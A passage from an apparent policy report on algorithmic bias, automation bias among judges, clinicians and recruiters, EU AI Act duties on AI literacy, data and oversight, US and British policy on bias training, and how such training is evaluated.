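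Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often disregarded the advice. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance in Kentucky would have raised the share of defendants released by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied risk scores that Virginia judges received when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored just low enough for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it. But fewer than half of all defendants with this recommendation avoided incarceration.

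The judges' departures from the scores differed by defendants' age and race. An appendix to the published version, by Stevenson and Doleac (2023), compares defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, so the shorter sentences for young defendants reflect a goal that the score leaves out. No such principle supports longer sentences for Black defendants, although case details that researchers couldn't see may explain part of the difference.

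Making judges follow the scores would have removed both kinds of discretion. In a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac found that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. They found that the scores had no clear effect on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that relied on the scores most. In the final version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety from the scores.

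An experiment gives clearer evidence that people interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes how researchers randomly assigned 340 judges to versions of one case that differed only in the defendant's wealth and whether the judge saw risk information. Seeing the risk information made judges less likely to lock up a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to lock up a poor one. Judges may also use scores to defend a decision they already prefer. In the pretrial hearings described in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions.

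Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar pattern in sentencing, where judges were more likely to reject a recommended alternative to jail when the defendant was Black. Ho, one of the researchers, suggests that judges pause before departing from the advice and be aware of unconscious bias, but the study didn't test either suggestion. A court or company could at least record every override and compare override rates among people with the same score to see whether there is a pattern to correct.

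### Whether users can learn to resist bad advice

Some evidence suggests that training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% among the general public. But training may not explain the gap, because cadets also differ from the public in many other ways, including their age and how the academy selected them. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and whatever protected the cadets from incorrect advice didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

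Expertise only partly protects people from a model's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

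*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower figure, with pathology experts giving up a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer in about 7% of 560 assessments. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, which makes the gap between the two results look larger than it is. The pathologists also changed a wrong judgement to a right one 29 times, compared with 38 changes for the worse. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

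Evidence that training reduces automation bias is mostly indirect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI when they also get AI-literacy training or a workflow designed for collaboration, but this doesn't show how much the training contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system only as a potential remedy.

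A warning could also do harm by making people distrust good advice. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer follows 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 5 of the right ones, making 13 mistakes. After a stern warning, she follows only 5 of the wrong ones but rejects 15 of the right ones, making 20 mistakes despite having less automation bias. In Beck's experiment, scepticism was associated with higher accuracy, but more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Scepticism might not improve accuracy with a more reliable AI.

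Practice with feedback seems more promising than a warning, because it can teach people when to trust a system. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and train on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also cites a randomised study in which a biased model's advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and explaining the advice didn't fully solve the problem.

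Another option is to hide the model's uncertain predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made fewer errors overall when uncertain predictions were hidden than when they saw wrong ones, but they missed more cases of illness. Recruiters might likewise overlook good applicants if an employer hid uncertain scores.

A trial could randomly assign recruiters to no training, a written warning, or practice on past applications with some biased advice, followed by feedback on what they missed. Several weeks later, the researchers would mix matched applications into the recruiters' ordinary work, with the AI favouring one group in some and giving sound advice in others. For each group of applicants, they would need to count how often recruiters follow biased recommendations and how often they reject sound ones. Otherwise, training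 that made recruiters distrust every recommendation for a woman could look like a success.

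## Training required of AI staff, and how courses are evaluated

European law requires companies to teach their staff about AI, but no longer requires them to ensure that they learn enough. The US government now opposes diversity training, and the British government dropped its own course on unconscious bias in 2021. None of these policies is based on evidence that a course made an AI system fairer, and very little such evidence exists.

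### Europe's duty to teach AI literacy

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. The article covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

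An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the mandatory AI literacy duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept a weaker duty. Since 27 July 2026 companies have had to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason.

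The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, along with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition doesn't mention bias. Article 4 comes closest to covering it, by requiring companies to consider the people on whom they will use a system. This gives an employer with a hiring model some reason to teach recruiters about applicants.

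It's less clear whether the article protects people from badly briefed labellers. It covers a company's own staff and others who deal with "the operation and use of AI systems" on the company's behalf. A freelancer who outlines dents on photographs for a client in another country produces training data but may never see the system in operation, so the article may not cover them.

### What the law asks about data

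The European Commission's *Article 10* relates much more closely to the problems in earlier sections. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against any they find. Their procedures must also cover labelling, the original purpose of any personal data, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

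That last requirement is a good one because it would have made the developers of the American health-care algorithm consider their assumption that spending represents illness. But a developer who believed the assumption could write it down and carry on. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is too much.

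Checking for bias often requires sensitive information such as ethnic origin, which nobody had recorded at St George's. The 2026 amendments let more organisations use such information to find and correct bias, including employers that deploy a high-risk system somebody else built. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work, and they must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. The permission doesn't require them to look for bias.

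The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Article 10 will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by certain safety laws from 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, the whole Act would have applied by August 2027. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a company that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid Article 10 as long as only private employers use it.

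### A legal duty to enable awareness

Article 14, which has the same new dates, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and override it. *EU AI Act human oversight* describes a separate provision that requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

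As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history doesn't show why lawmakers named only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the law assigns the duty badly. Providers have to enable awareness of the bias, but workload, tiredness and the working environment also affect how much people over-rely on a machine, and the deployer controls much of that. For example, a provider can't limit how many applications an employer gives each recruiter to review in a day.

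The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. "Automation Bias in the AI Act" sees a considerable risk that providers will treat this duty as only a requirement to notify. The paper would interpret it as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and recommends that technical standards refer to current research. Enforcement will be difficult either way, because a regulator often can't tell what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

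The experiments on AI advice support Laux and Ruschemeier's worry about merely notifying people of automation bias. The errors Beck's workers missed most often involved emissions rules, which a reminder about the bias wouldn't have taught them. NIST's warning that awareness of bias doesn't ensure control over it also applies. Laux and Ruschemeier add that people may overcorrect and reject good advice, a risk the law doesn't mention.

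### American policy since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which he called radical and wasteful. A second order that month told federal contractors to certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Lawyers for AI companies that sell to the government may therefore advise against any bias course if they are unsure which programmes violate the law.

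A third order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), concerned the models themselves. It argues that social agendas built into AI can distort its output, and calls DEI one of the most destructive of these ideologies. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI in AI.

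Federal agencies may now buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, and that the order allows exceptions for national security systems. Trump said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private marketplace.

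Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The question is a fair one, because correcting an error can look like promoting a group. Somebody who saw only that the health-care model's new target selected more Black patients might call it a social agenda, but it also found more of the sick, which is what a truth-seeking rule ought to reward. (The order covers language models, so it wouldn't apply to this one.)

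Agencies spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to. Their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause around the start of October, and some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon sent guidance to its own buyers later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

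The July order sets conditions for models but doesn't specify what their developers must learn. A contractor could still teach engineers to test whether labels or targets are wrong for some groups, and would have a good argument that this helps make models accurate.

### Why Britain dropped its course

On 15 December 2020 British ministers announced that they would phase out unconscious bias training in the civil service, and encouraged other public employers to do the same. They relied on a review by the Behavioural Insights Team, which found "no evidence that this training changes behaviour in the long term" or improves the representation of women and minorities, as quoted in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2020). Ministers also mentioned emerging evidence of harm, the poor repeatability of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and the lack of a recognised way to check a course's quality.

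Some of this evidence was presented as stronger than it is. The meta-analysis of 492 studies by Forscher and colleagues was described as a review of unconscious bias training, but it pooled experiments on changing implicit associations, nearly all of them single sessions. The references for the claim that telling people to suppress stereotypes can backfire include the 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues, which didn't test training.

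The timing is also odd, because officials had already decided in an internal review in January 2020 to phase out the training, while the December statement described the evidence summary as commissioned "earlier this year". The summary may have documented a decision they had already made. The decision could still have been right, as the New York police trial, published the same year, found little sign that a day's training changed what officers did.

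Later ministers made stronger claims about the evidence. In April 2024 Baroness Barran told the House of Lords that the 2020 review had "concluded that unconscious bias training was ineffective", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about recent reports on unconscious bias training* (2024). The passage ministers quoted in 2020 reported a lack of evidence for lasting change, which could mean that the courses don't work or that few people had tested them properly.

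The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, called the decision to scrap unconscious bias training "absolutely illogical" and complained that it had seen none of the evidence. Another union, Prospect, accepted in *Scrapping unconscious bias training without an alternative is unacceptable* (2020) that the training's effectiveness was debatable, but pointed to data on appraisals and career progression that suggested a real problem. An opinion article in Civil Service World, *There is evidence of workplace bias in the civil service*, argued that ministers had avoided this evidence of systemic bias. The unions were right that bias can exist even if the training doesn't reduce it, but unequal appraisals aren't evidence that the training would have fixed them.

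### What replaced it

The courses left the shared civil service curriculum in January 2021, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2021). Ministers planned to include inclusion and diversity in core training and leadership modules, because they thought a stand-alone course could become a box-ticking exercise. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for International Trade* records that the department had already stopped requiring the unconscious bias course in November 2019. It switched to a course called Diversity and Inclusion, then in 2020 to Inclusion in the Civil Service. Civil Service World's *Civil service diversity training to be reformed* describes a later plan to change diversity training again, with more emphasis on impartiality and "rigorous evidence".

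Ministers wanted decisions based on clear evidence of what works, but their 2020 statement cited no trial showing that the replacement had changed anyone's behaviour. There was better evidence for two other practices they mentioned, hiding applicants' identities during recruitment and using standardised assessments. These resemble the structured procedures that did fairly well in the review by Merla and colleagues.

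Frederick Herbert, writing on a London School of Economics blog, argues for keeping the training as a foundation for other measures, because awareness is usually necessary to change behaviour, though not enough by itself. This may be true of a manager deciding whether to adopt a new procedure. It's less convincing for the recruiters who follow the procedure. If it hides applicants' names, recruiters can't react to them, whether or not they have heard of implicit bias.

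### Teaching the person or examining the rule

The Wisconsin habit-breaking course taught students to notice and replace their own reactions. Courses on AI literacy tend to start from the technology. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, suggests a curriculum in three stages:

| Stage | Suggested content |
|---|---|
| Basic | Terms and history, types of AI, general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play |
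| Advanced | The organisation's role as developer or user, how its own systems work, their specific risks and legal status |
| Role-specific | Technical, legal or ethical topics, depending on the person's job |

The outline isn't binding and doesn't list bias by name. A teacher could cover biased labels under "specific risks" or ethics, or could spend the day on how language models work and the company's legal duties without mentioning who labelled the data. The regulator requires no certificate or standard format, but recommends keeping records because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care if somebody is harmed.

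A course on institutional bias would need different exercises. Article 10 supplies useful questions: why someone first collected the data, what the data are supposed to measure, and which gaps matter. A teacher could give staff the warehouse company's payroll files and ask who is missing from them and who counts as a bad hire, questions staff can answer without examining their own attitudes.

Who attends a course also matters. At CarCorp, business analysts proposed the credit-score cut-off of 500, so a course for data scientists alone would have missed them. The regulator's first step is to list everyone who develops, operates or uses a system, but this might also miss the analysts if the company takes "developing" to mean writing code. Britain's plan to put inclusion into leadership modules has the advantage of reaching leaders, who can change a rule once they see whom it excludes.

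### What evaluations measure

An evaluation can ask whether participants liked a course, what they know afterwards, what they believe, or what they do. For people who build AI, the most useful outcome is whether their next model treats people more fairly. Four studies of people who build, label for or use such systems stop at different points:

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
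| van Rijn and colleagues, fact sheet on implicit bias | 280 trained adults describing or rating robots | 371 untrained adults, recruited separately | Knowledge, bias-test choices and labels |
| Shepperd and colleagues, workshop on judgement | 410 software developers | Developers who hadn't attended | Size of the anchoring effect on an estimate |
| Cowgill and colleagues, reminder and technical guide | About 400 engineers | Random assignment, including groups without help | Bias and accuracy of the models they built |
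| Open University, training and AI alerts | Tutors in focus groups | None | Tutors' views |

Only the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues measured a model's fairness, and it tested a reminder and a short paper rather than a full course. Most of the engineers didn't follow the paper's advice. A satisfaction survey could easily have missed this, because people may rate a guide highly without using it.

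The Open University project is the most recent of the four. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from the British government's technology department, describes the project's system for alerting tutors to students who may need help. Tutors generally trusted the alerts, and the focus groups suggested that training and professional judgement kept them from following predictions uncritically. This may be true, but nobody compared trained with untrained tutors or counted how often either group followed a wrong alert. Focus groups may also miss over-reliance, because people may not realise they rely on a machine too much.

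Article 4 does little to encourage better evaluations. Even before the 2026 amendments, European Commission guidance in *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers* stated that companies had no duty to measure what employees know. The German regulator suggests checking regularly whether a course has met its objectives, but a company whose objective is "staff will understand AI" can use a quiz to show that it was met.

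Materials from another project in the DSIT report could provide a harder test. Coefficient Systems had language models rank CVs that were nearly identical except for the name, 200 times for each of four jobs. One model tended to favour women and Black candidates for a job in human resources, and men and Asian candidates for one in software engineering. A company could randomly assign engineers to a course, ask everyone to build a screening tool from the same language model, and run each tool on CVs like these. Because the favoured groups change with the job, engineers who checked only one vacancy would miss part of the problem.

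Matched CVs can't reveal a badly chosen target, so a course on institutional bias needs a different test. A university could give students patient records containing both past costs and chronic conditions, and ask them to build a model that finds the sickest patients. Half the class, chosen at random, would take the course beforehand. Suppose 80% of untrained students predict cost and the course lowers this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of students needed in each group is about

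$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.2^2} \approx 78$$

Many universities have computing classes of that size. The teacher would have to leave the health-care case out of the course, because students who had already studied it might only be remembering the answer.
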